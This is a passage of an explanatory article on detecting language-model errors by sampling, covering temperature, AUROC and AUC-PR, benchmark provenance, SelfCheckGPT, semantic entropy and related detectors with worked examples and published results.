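# Detecting LLM Errors by Sampling, and How Test Sets Shape the Results

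## What is an error detector, and how is its performance measured?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. When the text is a question, the model continues it with an answer, which is usually fluent and sometimes wrong. An error detector is a second program that takes in the answer, and often other output from the same model, and returns a score that is higher the more likely the answer is to be wrong. Sampling-based detectors compute this score by asking the model the same question several times and checking how much the answers disagree. Researchers measure a detector's performance on a test set, a collection of questions with answers already marked right or wrong. The result depends a good deal on where the wrong answers came from.

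The model whose errors the detector should catch is the target model.

### Why the same question gets different answers

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. For token *i* with score $z_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

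where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for an imaginary customer-support program with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring token, "look up order", has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. The lowest-scoring one, "deny request", goes the other way, from about 0.1% to 8%. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the favourite, and a high one spreads it out.

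The program can then pick a token in two ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and the resulting text is called the greedy answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and an answer drawn this way at a temperature above zero is called a sample. Either way, the program appends the chosen token and computes new scores from the longer text, so one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

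Temperature alone can change how much disagreement a detector finds. For the same model and question, the chance that five samples all begin with the token "look up order" is about 50% at temperature 0.5, 10% at temperature 1 and 2% at temperature 2. This chance is the token's probability at each temperature, raised to the fifth power.

Raising the temperature at every step makes the choice of each token more varied, but it can make whole answers less varied, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a toy language model. This can happen if the most likely first token has many different continuations while an unlikely one leads to a single stock phrase, because a higher temperature then produces the stock phrase more often.

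At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so most software decodes greedily instead. Commercial LLM services still return varying answers at this setting, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out, even though greedy decoding should give the same text every time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences to the hardware and to how many requests the system processes together, which cause tiny rounding differences in early tokens that grow into different chains of reasoning. Some reasoning models don't accept temperature zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark.

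In practice, researchers often use an answer close to the greedy one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten samples per question at temperature 1 to compute their detector's score. They drew one more answer at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and marked it right or wrong.

Disagreement between samples can signal an error because a model with no usable information about the answer can spread its probability over many answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. But samples can also agree fairly closely and still be wrong. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3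 in all ten trials, while the correct count is 1.

### Error, hallucination, confabulation

Most papers on this subject call what they detect a "hallucination", a word with no settled meaning. Kalai and colleagues use it only for errors that are plausible falsehoods, so a misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

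Two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal, use "confabulation" in nearly opposite ways. Farquhar and colleagues reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right answer (KRASG12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRASG12D). Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation only if no rewording, instruction or decoding setting brings out the correct answer. They would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion", since the model sometimes answers correctly. If a model repeats a popular misconception every time, Kim and colleagues call that a confabulation, while Farquhar and colleagues explicitly do not.

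NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word in a third sense. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, applies the word to any confidently stated false content and to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same context.

The term "error" avoids these problems because it requires only a verdict on the answer, not a theory of the cause, a judgement about confidence, or a claim about what would happen on another run. It also matches what researchers count. Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect confabulations, but they tested whether their score predicts *incorrect* answers, including consistent mistakes that they say their method does not suit. They therefore describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

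The answer "I don't know" is hard to classify, whichever term is used. A grader who compares it with a reference answer may mark it wrong, even though it misleads nobody. How it is marked affects a detector's measured performance, because Kim and colleagues found that existing detectors flag such replies more readily than confident mistakes.

### From scores to alarms

A detector's score does nothing until somebody picks a threshold and flags every answer that reaches it. Three rates then describe the outcome:

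- Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are errors.

Suppose a detector scores six answers, giving the three wrong ones 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the three correct ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two errors and one correct answer, so recall is 2/3, the false positive rate is 1/3 and precision is 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags the third error without flagging any more correct answers, which raises recall to 1 and precision to 3/4. Raising it to 0.8 brings precision to 1, but the detector then misses two of the three errors.

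A detector's results depend on the threshold, so researchers usually report a single figure that covers all thresholds. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with a tie counting as half.

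This makes it easy to calculate by hand. Three errors and three correct answers make nine pairs of one error and one correct answer. A pair counts as 1 if the error has the higher score, ½ if the scores are tied, and 0 otherwise.

| | Correct answer, 0.6 | Correct answer, 0.3 | Correct answer, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Error, 0.6** | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| **Error, 0.4** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

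The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and so does one that gives every answer the same score, because all its pairs are ties.

Ties matter for sampling-based detectors. If the score is the fraction of five samples that contradict the answer, it can take only six values, so many pairs in a large test set will have equal scores. AUROC also depends only on the ranking of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold.

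Farquhar and colleagues report a second measure, based on refusing to answer. They discard the answers with the worst scores, compute accuracy on the rest, and average that accuracy over many cut-offs. In the toy example, refusing the three answers that score 0.6 or more raises accuracy from 1/2 to 2/3. This measure is closer to what a user would notice, but it is more sensitive than AUROC to how accurate the model was before any refusals.

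### Why the share of errors matters

AUROC compares one error with one correct answer, so it makes no difference how common errors are. Precision is another matter. Write π for the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Out of *N* answers, π*N* are wrong and the detector flags *r*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are right and it flags *f*(1 − π)*N* of those. Therefore

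$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here is a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, run on 1,000 answers at three base rates:

| Base rate | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |
| 2% | 16 | 196 | 0.08 |

The detector is the same in every row, but the share of its alarms that are false depends on how often the model errs. One alarm in five is false on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, compared with more than nine in ten when the model errs 2% of the time.

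AUC-PR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, does depend on the base rate. One common way to compute it is to multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that point and add up the results. In the toy example, each error found adds 1/3 to recall, and the precisions at those points are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the AUC-PR is about 0.81.

What counts as a good AUC-PR depends on the test set's base rate of errors, π. A random scorer flags errors and correct answers at the same rate, so *r* equals *f* at every threshold, the two cancel in the formula, and precision equals π. Its AUC-PR is therefore also π, apart from some noise in a small sample. An AUC-PR of 0.5 is no better than random if half the answers are wrong, but very good if 2% are. This assumes that errors are the positive class. Some researchers use correct answers as the positive class instead, which makes a random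 scorer's AUC-PR 1 − π.

### A score belongs to a detector and a test set together

The base rate is only one of the things a test set brings to the result. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination detection, put the general point into a formula. For a detector *d* and a benchmark *B*, meaning a test set together with its rules for labelling and scoring, the reported score is

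$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\big[\mu_B(\hat{\ell},\ell)\big], \qquad \hat{\ell} = \Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

It looks worse than it is. The benchmark supplies an input *x*, an answer *y*, whatever evidence *E* the detector may consult, and a label ℓ. The detector returns its output. The function Π converts that output into the form the benchmark requires, for instance by applying a threshold, and μ gives a mark for how well the converted output matches the label. The score is the average mark over $D_B$, the benchmark's own mix of cases. (Taken literally this describes accuracy, which marks one answer at a time. AUROC averages over pairs of answers, but it depends on the benchmark in just the same way.)

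*B* therefore affects every part of the formula except *d*, so changing the benchmark can change the score even when the detector stays the same.

Belikova and Rykov show how much a detector's score can depend on the choice of metric. They took 376 cases in which one annotator had marked faulty text strictly inside the combined region marked by the other annotators. They scored the narrower markings as if a detector had produced them, with the combined region as the reference. The markings scored 0.032 on a metric that requires identical boundaries, 0.605 on one based on shared characters, and 1.000 on one that accepts any marking inside the reference region.

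They also classify benchmarks by provenance, meaning how the errors got there. Provenance shapes the error distribution, which is how often each kind of error occurs among the wrong answers. They support this part with an argument and a survey of existing benchmarks, but no comparable measurement, and experiments are needed to show whether scores carry over from one provenance to another. They distinguish three kinds of provenance.

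A natural error is one that a model makes while doing a task in the ordinary way, without anyone deciding in advance what the mistake will be. RAGTruth, for example, collected the output of models that answer from retrieved documents, and annotators then looked for statements that the documents contradict or do not support.

An elicited error (Belikova and Rykov say "semi-natural") is also the model's own, but it is made under conditions chosen to make errors likely. For PsiloQA, a benchmark that Belikova and Rykov helped to build, the researchers withheld the text that the model needed to answer the questions. The resulting mix of errors leans towards the kinds that models make when they lack the source text.

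An injected error, also called a "synthetic" error, is one that a rule, a person or another model deliberately wrote into an answer. Much of the HaluEval benchmark consists of such errors. Its makers instructed a language model to write false answers, then filtered the results. Injecting errors lets researchers control their number and type, but the process may leave its own traces in the answers.

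Whether an error is natural or elicited depends on what counts as the ordinary task. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the context passages from all their question sets because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. One set, SQuAD, is a reading test whose answers are in Wikipedia passages, so removing the passages elicits errors much as PsiloQA does. Another, NQ-Open, consists of real Google queries chosen to be answerable without any source text, so its errors are natural. The paper's headline figures average over both kinds of error.

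## How do detectors turn disagreement between samples into a score?

Sampling-based detectors descend from a technique for getting better answers out of a model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave language models arithmetic and commonsense problems, with a prompt that led the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer. Instead of taking the greedy answer, they drew up to 40 samples per problem, threw away the reasoning and let the final answers vote:

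$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer in the *i*-th of *m* samples, and $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if that answer is *a* and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the most common answer.

One problem used by Wang and colleagues asks how far Henry rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if he first stopped after 20 miles and stopped again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B answered 40, because it subtracted the first 20 miles but not the last 15. Two of its samples reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems,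 taking the most common answer among 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

If that hypothesis is right, the size of the majority should also help predict whether its answer is correct. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and they proposed low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. If 30 of 40 samples give the answer 25, the agreement is 0.75, and one minus the agreement, 0.25, can be used as an error score.

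Another method weights each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the sample, adjusted for length. This made little difference to PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 74.1% with the weights and 74.4% without them, because the model gave all its samples similar probabilities. Plain counting also needs only the text of the answers.

Voting requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for "25" but hard for a paragraph. Wang and colleagues noted that their method could extend to open-ended text, given a good measure of whether two texts agree. Later detectors differ mainly in how they measure agreement.

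### SelfCheckGPT: comparing an answer with the samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, wanted to find false sentences in whole passages, using only the text that a model returns. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain the main answer, *R*, which is the text to check. Manakul and colleagues generated it at temperature 0 with beam search, a decoding method that keeps several partial texts going and returns the most probable one.
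2. Send the same prompt again to draw *N* samples. They used 20, at temperature 1.
3. Split *R* into sentences and compare each sentence with each sample.
4. Average the results over the samples to get a score for the sentence. Average the sentence scores to get a score for the passage.

They tried five ways of doing the comparison. The simplest to describe is the prompting variant, which shows an LLM one sample and one sentence and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Writing $x_i^n$ for the result of comparing sentence *i* with sample *n*, the score is

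$$S_{\text{Prompt}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

For example, a sentence with 14 yeses, 5 noes and one unusable reply scores 5.5/20, or about 0.28. The comparison needs a fairly capable model. GPT-3 gave a clear yes or no 98% of the time, but a smaller GPT-3 model and LLaMA failed at the task in early trials.

A cheaper variant uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A relatively small model, DeBERTa, reads the sample and the sentence and produces a raw score for each of the three outcomes. Manakul and colleagues keep only the scores for entailment, $z_e$, and contradiction, $z_c$:

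$$P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\exp(z_e)+\exp(z_c)}, \qquad S_{\text{NLI}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

Here $r_i$ is the sentence and $S^n$ the sample.

Because the formula drops the neutral outcome, a sample that never mentions a fact can still produce a substantial contradiction score. Suppose the sentence gives somebody's birthplace and the sample omits it. The NLI model might assign 90% to neutral, 6% to contradiction and 4% to entailment, which the formula turns into a contradiction score of 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. That score depends on two small probabilities that may mean very little. In the prompting variant, by contrast, the correct reply is "No", because a sample that omits the birthplace doesn't support the sentence. A true detail that the model seldom includes can get a high error score this way.

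The remaining three variants are less direct:

- The BERTScore variant uses a measure of how similar two sentences are, based on the vectors that a language model computes for their tokens. It finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages those similarities and subtracts the average from 1. Two sentences that differ only in a date can still be very similar by this measure.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A separate program answers them twice, once from the main answer and once from a sample. The basic score is the share of samples that lead to a different choice, averaged over the questions, with an adjustment for questions that the text can't answer.
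- The *n*-gram variant counts words or short word sequences in the samples and the main answer together. In its best-performing form it takes the rarest single token in the sentence and returns the negative logarithm of that token's frequency.

The last of these is crude, but it could work because words missing from the samples tend to score higher. GPT-3's passages averaged about 185 tokens, so 20 samples and the main answer total about 3,900. A birth year that appears only in the main answer scores −ln(1/3,900), or about 8.3, while one that appears once in every text scores about 5.2. However, an unusual but harmless adjective that appears only once also scores 8.3. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, reduces this problem by adding to each token's frequency the frequencies of tokens with very similar word vectors, so a synonym in the samples lowers the word's score.

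Manakul and colleagues got their best results from prompting, but NLI came close, and they suggest it as the practical choice because it requires less computation.

### Semantic entropy: grouping the samples by meaning

Semantic entropy is computed from how much the samples agree with each other, which SelfCheckGPT does not check. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it the following year.

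Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 0 if one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Entropy computed over the exact wording of answers overstates a model's uncertainty when the model phrases one answer in several ways. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1), for an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the model now gives the same city 90% of the time. Merging the two phrasings gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

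The method automatically groups two differently phrased answers together if each entails the other. The program attaches the question to both answers before comparing them, because "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything. It takes the samples one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. A sample joins a group if it and that first member entail each other, and starts a new group if none fits. Kuhn and colleagues checked the comparisons by labelling 300 generations by hand, and found them 92.7% accurate on one question set and 95.5% on another.

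Each group *c* then gets a probability, $P(c \mid x)$, where *x* is the question, and the semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

The standard version computes each group's probability by adding up the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. A long answer has a lower probability than a short one simply because its probability is the product of more token probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability per token and then rescale so that the groups sum to 1. They say this averaging has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. The discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of samples in each group. It performs about as well, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that weighting the votes hardly mattered.

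The discrete version is easy to compute by hand. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and six samples say Canberra, three say Sydney and one says Melbourne, each in various wordings. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

If the answer is Canberra in all ten samples, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten answers are different, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the maximum for ten samples.

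The 2023 paper estimated the entropy with a slightly different formula, the unweighted average of −log *P* over the groups. Taken literally, this gives a small group as much influence as a large one. For the two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 1.20 nats, while the true entropy is 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues switched to the weighted sum and report much better results.

### Where grouping fails

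Semantic entropy depends on how the samples are grouped. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in two. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so mutual entailment fails and the program makes two groups. On those three samples alone, the discrete entropy would be 0.64 nats, even though the answers don't conflict and the reference answer is 1998. Semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer, whereas entropy over the exact wording did not.

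Grouping can also fail by merging answers that differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found that their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to the question of what encephalitis inflames. The question depends on that distinction, so merging the two hides a real disagreement. They recommend checking some actual groupings before using the method in production.

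A looser rule would fix the date problem. For short claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues group two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", even though the two full dates contradict each other. If the program compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, the grouping therefore depends on the order of the answers. All three go into one group if "1998" comes first, but the two full dates go into separate groups if either of them comes first. The strict rule has less of this problem because sameness of meaning is, at least in principle, transitive.

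*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) avoids entailment comparisons by representing each sample as a vector, grouping samples whose vectors lie close together, and computing the entropy over those groups. It still needs a rule for how close vectors must be to share a group, and how much a missing day and month should matter depends on the question.

### Scores without groups

Another option is to compare the samples in pairs, without sorting them. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of detectors for small models, draws five samples at temperature 0.7 and breaks each into a set of short claims. The agreement between two samples is the number of claims they share, divided by the number of distinct claims across both. If one sample contains the claims "painter", "born in 1950" and "born in Leeds", and another contains the same claims but with York instead of Leeds, they share two of four distinct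 claims, so their agreement is 0.5. Five samples make ten pairs, and the disagreement score is 1 minus the average agreement over those pairs.

Pairwise scores can capture partial agreement, which is useful for longer answers. The comparison can be much simpler than Cherif's. As a baseline, Kuhn and colleagues measured how much wording two samples share, but with this measure paraphrases can again count as disagreement.

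Even when every comparison between two samples gives a yes or no, the choice of formula affects which questions look most doubtful. The table gives three scores for ten samples, depending on how many of the samples give each answer.

| Number of samples giving each answer | Share outside the largest group | Share of pairs that disagree | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
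| 9, 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| all different | 0.90 | 1 | 2.30 |

A 5, 5 split shows less agreement than a 6, 3, 1 split when measured by the size of the majority, but more agreement by the other two scores. These differences can change the ranking, which is all that AUROC depends on, so two detectors that use different scores can get different AUROCs from the same samples and groups.

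EigenScore, part of the detector INSIDE (Chen and colleagues, 2024), uses vectors that the model computes internally as it produces each sample. These vectors represent the samples' meanings. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as a calculation from the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which records how the vectors vary together. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one direction. If all the samples had the same vector, every eigenvalue would be zero. If the vectors differed along a single line, one eigenvalue would be positive and the rest zero. Samples scattered in many directions would give several large eigenvalues. The method uses the spread of the vectors as a proxy for the spread of meanings, so it doesn't require judging whether two answers are equivalent.

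### Checking only the key facts

All the methods so far repeat the original question. Gupta and colleagues' own detector, ConFactCheck, asks new questions about the particular facts in the answer.

The paper's example is the sentence "Argentina won the World Cup in the years, 1978, 1986 and 2006." Standard language-processing software picks out the named entities, here "Argentina", "World Cup" and the list of years. For each of these key facts, a small question-writing model produces a question that the fact should answer. An LLM, either the target model or a different one, answers each question at low temperature, and another LLM judges whether the new answer matches the original. In the example, the new answer for the years is 1978, 1986 and 2022, so that fact scores 1 for a mismatch and the other two score 0.

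Gupta and colleagues then run a second check on the facts that match. They test statistically whether the probabilities of the five most likely tokens for the regenerated fact look uniform. If they do, no token was clearly the most likely, and the detector counts the fact as an error despite the match. The sentence's score is the average over its facts. If both matching facts in the Argentina sentence pass this check, the sentence scores 1/3, and the detector can also identify the years as the faulty part.

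ConFactCheck measures disagreement between an answer and the replies to follow-up questions. It is only loosely a sampling-based detector, because it doesn't draw repeated samples for the same prompt, and with greedy decoding it would give the same result every time. SAC³, which asks reworded versions of the original question, relies on a similar kind of disagreement.

The follow-up questions can also be flawed. Gupta and colleagues mention "Who was the building named after?", which doesn't say which building. They also describe an answer that correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, although it was built from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the answer because of the date, but the test set labeled it correct because it named the right building.

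### What the detectors cost, and what access they need

Asking a question ten times takes roughly ten times as much compute as asking it once, and comparing the answers adds to that. Gupta and colleagues timed several detectors on NQ-Open, with LLaMA 3.1 8B as the target model.

| Detector | Samples or model calls | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 20 | 58.9 |
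| SAC³ | 5 | 15.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 20 | 13.4 |
| ConFactCheck | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 10 | 4.9 |

The middle column is a poor measure of how much computation each method needs. INSIDE makes more than twice as many calls as ConFactCheck but takes about half the time. The column also counts calls differently for each method. For SelfCheckGPT, it gives the number of samples and leaves out the comparisons, which add many calls when answers are long. Manakul and colleagues' passages averaged eight sentences, so the prompting variant needs 20 samples and then 8 × 20 = 160 further calls to compare each sentence with each sample. For ConFactCheck, the figure is the average number of key facts plus one call to the judge, and it leaves out the question-writing model.

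Semantic entropy also takes computing to compare the samples. Ten samples require nine comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all mean different things, with each comparison made in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues considered this a minor addition because one comparison with their small entailment model took less time than generating a single token with the main model. Farquhar and colleagues, however, chose GPT-3.5 to compare sentence-length answers, so each comparison requires an LLM call. They estimate that the whole procedure takes about ten times as much computing as answering once, and say that around five samples are plenty.

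Checking long text requires much more sampling. To check a biography, Farquhar and colleagues have an LLM break it into factual claims, write six questions for each claim, and draw three new answers to each question, for a total of 18 answers per claim. Their 21 biographies contained 150 claims, so one biography needs about 129 extra answers on average, not counting the work of comparing them.

Some of this generation is redundant. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that over 70% of pairs of samples from Llama 2 began with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". A model computes the same next-token probabilities from the same preceding text, so their program stores the probabilities from earlier samples and reuses them until the new sample diverges. This reuse doesn't change the distribution of samples.

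Gao and colleagues then add two shortcuts that make the samples more alike, which is risky because the detector measures how much they differ. If a stored token was the model's most probable choice and had a probability above 0.8, the program reuses it instead of sampling again. For tokens that seem to contribute little to the answer, the program multiplies the raw scores by 1.4, which at their temperature of 0.8 is equivalent to lowering the temperature to about 0.57.

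Generation ran 1.9 to 2.8 times faster, close to the "up to 3x" in the paper's summary. The paper's text gives the largest AUROC loss as 2.9 percentage points, but its results include a drop of 5.0, from 65.1 to 60.1, for SelfCheckGPT with the Mistral model on SQuAD. Average AUROC across all the detectors barely changed. In a breakdown of the steps, exact reuse alone skipped 56.9% of the token computations, and the two shortcuts together raised this to 66.8%, so most of the reduction seems possible without altering the samples.

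Which methods a user can run depends on what the model's provider reveals. SelfCheckGPT, pairwise comparison and discrete semantic entropy need only the text of the answers. Standard semantic entropy and ConFactCheck's second check also need token probabilities, although Gupta and colleagues point out that a different, openly available model can supply them. EigenScore in its original form needs the model's internal vectors, and reusing stored computations requires control over the software that runs the model, but most commercial services give users neither.

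### Scores for an answer and scores for a question

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy can start from the same samples, but SelfCheckGPT scores a specific answer, while semantic entropy scores the question. SelfCheckGPT compares the given answer with the samples, so its score depends on that answer. Semantic entropy is computed from the samples alone, so the score is the same for every answer to the question.

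In the earlier example of ten samples about Australia's capital, six were Canberra, three were Sydney and one was Melbourne. A simple answer-specific score is the share of samples that disagree with the answer being scored.

| Answer to check | Share of samples that disagree | Semantic entropy of the samples (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Sydney | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | 0.9 | 0.90 |
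| Perth | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy gives the right answer and the three wrong ones the same score because its formula doesn't include the answer being checked. If all ten samples were Canberra, the entropy would be 0 even when checking the answer Perth. The answer-specific score for Perth would be 1.

Leaving the answer being checked out of the score matters less in ordinary use, because that answer comes from the same model as the samples. The low-temperature answer that Farquhar and colleagues mark right or wrong isn't used to calculate the entropy, but it will usually belong to the largest group of samples. High entropy then means that the model often gives other answers, which is a reason to doubt this one. A question-level score is also enough for deciding whether the model should answer a question at all, though it can't identify the false sentence in a paragraph.

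ConFactCheck's score is answer-specific because it takes the facts it checks from the answer. EigenScore and average pairwise agreement are question-level when they are calculated from the samples alone. Majority voting can produce either kind of score. The share of samples outside the largest group is a question-level score, but it equals the answer-specific score if the answer being checked won the vote.

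Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies falls in between. For each question, it computes the entropy over three new answers plus the original claim, so the claim affects the score only as one of four equally weighted answers. If all four agree, the entropy is 0. If the three new answers agree with each other and contradict the claim, the groups have sizes 3 and 1, and the discrete entropy is 0.56 nats. The entropy is the same if the claim agrees with two of the new answers and the third contradicts them. An answer-specific score would treat these cases very differently, because all three new answers contradict the claim in the first case and only one does in the second.

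## How well do these detectors find a model's own mistakes?

The two studies that established sampling-based detection tested it on language models' own errors. The results were good, but later tests on other tasks and models have been more mixed.

### GPT-3's biographies

In 2023 Manakul and colleagues had no standard test set, so they made one. They picked 238 subjects, nearly all people, from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia article openings. They chose only from the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure subjects. They then had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each subject.

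Most of the sentences GPT-3 wrote contained errors. Human annotators labelled 761 of the 1,908 sentences entirely wrong (39.9%), 631 partly wrong (33.1%) and 516 accurate (27.0%). Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement on whether a sentence contained an error was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the worse label was used.

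Because 73% of the sentences contained an error, a random scorer would get an AUC-PR of 0.73. The table compares the detectors' results with a random scorer's on each of three tasks. The detectors used 20 samples per passage.

| What the detector must find | Random scorer | Best score from GPT-3's token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | SelfCheckGPT, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with any error | 0.730 | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
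| Entirely wrong sentences, in passages that are not wrong throughout | 0.297 | 0.389 | 0.452 | 0.532 |
| Accurate sentences | 0.270 | 0.540 | 0.661 | 0.671 |

The score of 0.934 is about three quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score, which is less impressive than it looks. On the task in the middle row, the same detector's score is only a third of the way.

Manakul and colleagues set up the harder task by removing 32 passages in which every sentence was entirely wrong. Those passages contain 276 sentences, 36% of all the entirely wrong ones. Their errors are probably easy for a sampling-based detector to find, because a model with no information about a person is likely to generate different details in each sample. The task also counts partly wrong sentences as negatives, although the samples may contradict those too.

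Manakul and colleagues also checked the sentences against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. With the prompting variant, this barely changed the AUC-PR for finding sentences with any error (0.936), but raised it from 0.532 to 0.653 on the harder task of finding the worst sentences in a partly true passage. GPT-3's own samples were therefore nearly as useful as a real source for the first task, but clearly worse for the harder one.

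They also averaged the sentence scores to rank whole passages. The correlation with the human labels was 0.78 using 20 samples and 0.76 using four, so most of the benefit came from the first few samples.

### Semantic entropy on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues ran a much broader test, published in *Nature* in 2024. They used five question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). The six models they tested had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and included three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. Each model answered 400 test questions from each set, with one sentence per answer, giving 12,000 answers in all. Farquhar and colleagues used language models to mark the answers against the reference answers, and checked this marking against human judgements.

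Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy from ten samples had an AUROC of 0.790. They compared it with three alternatives:

- Entropy over the exact wording of the same samples scored 0.691, so grouping by meaning was worth about ten points.
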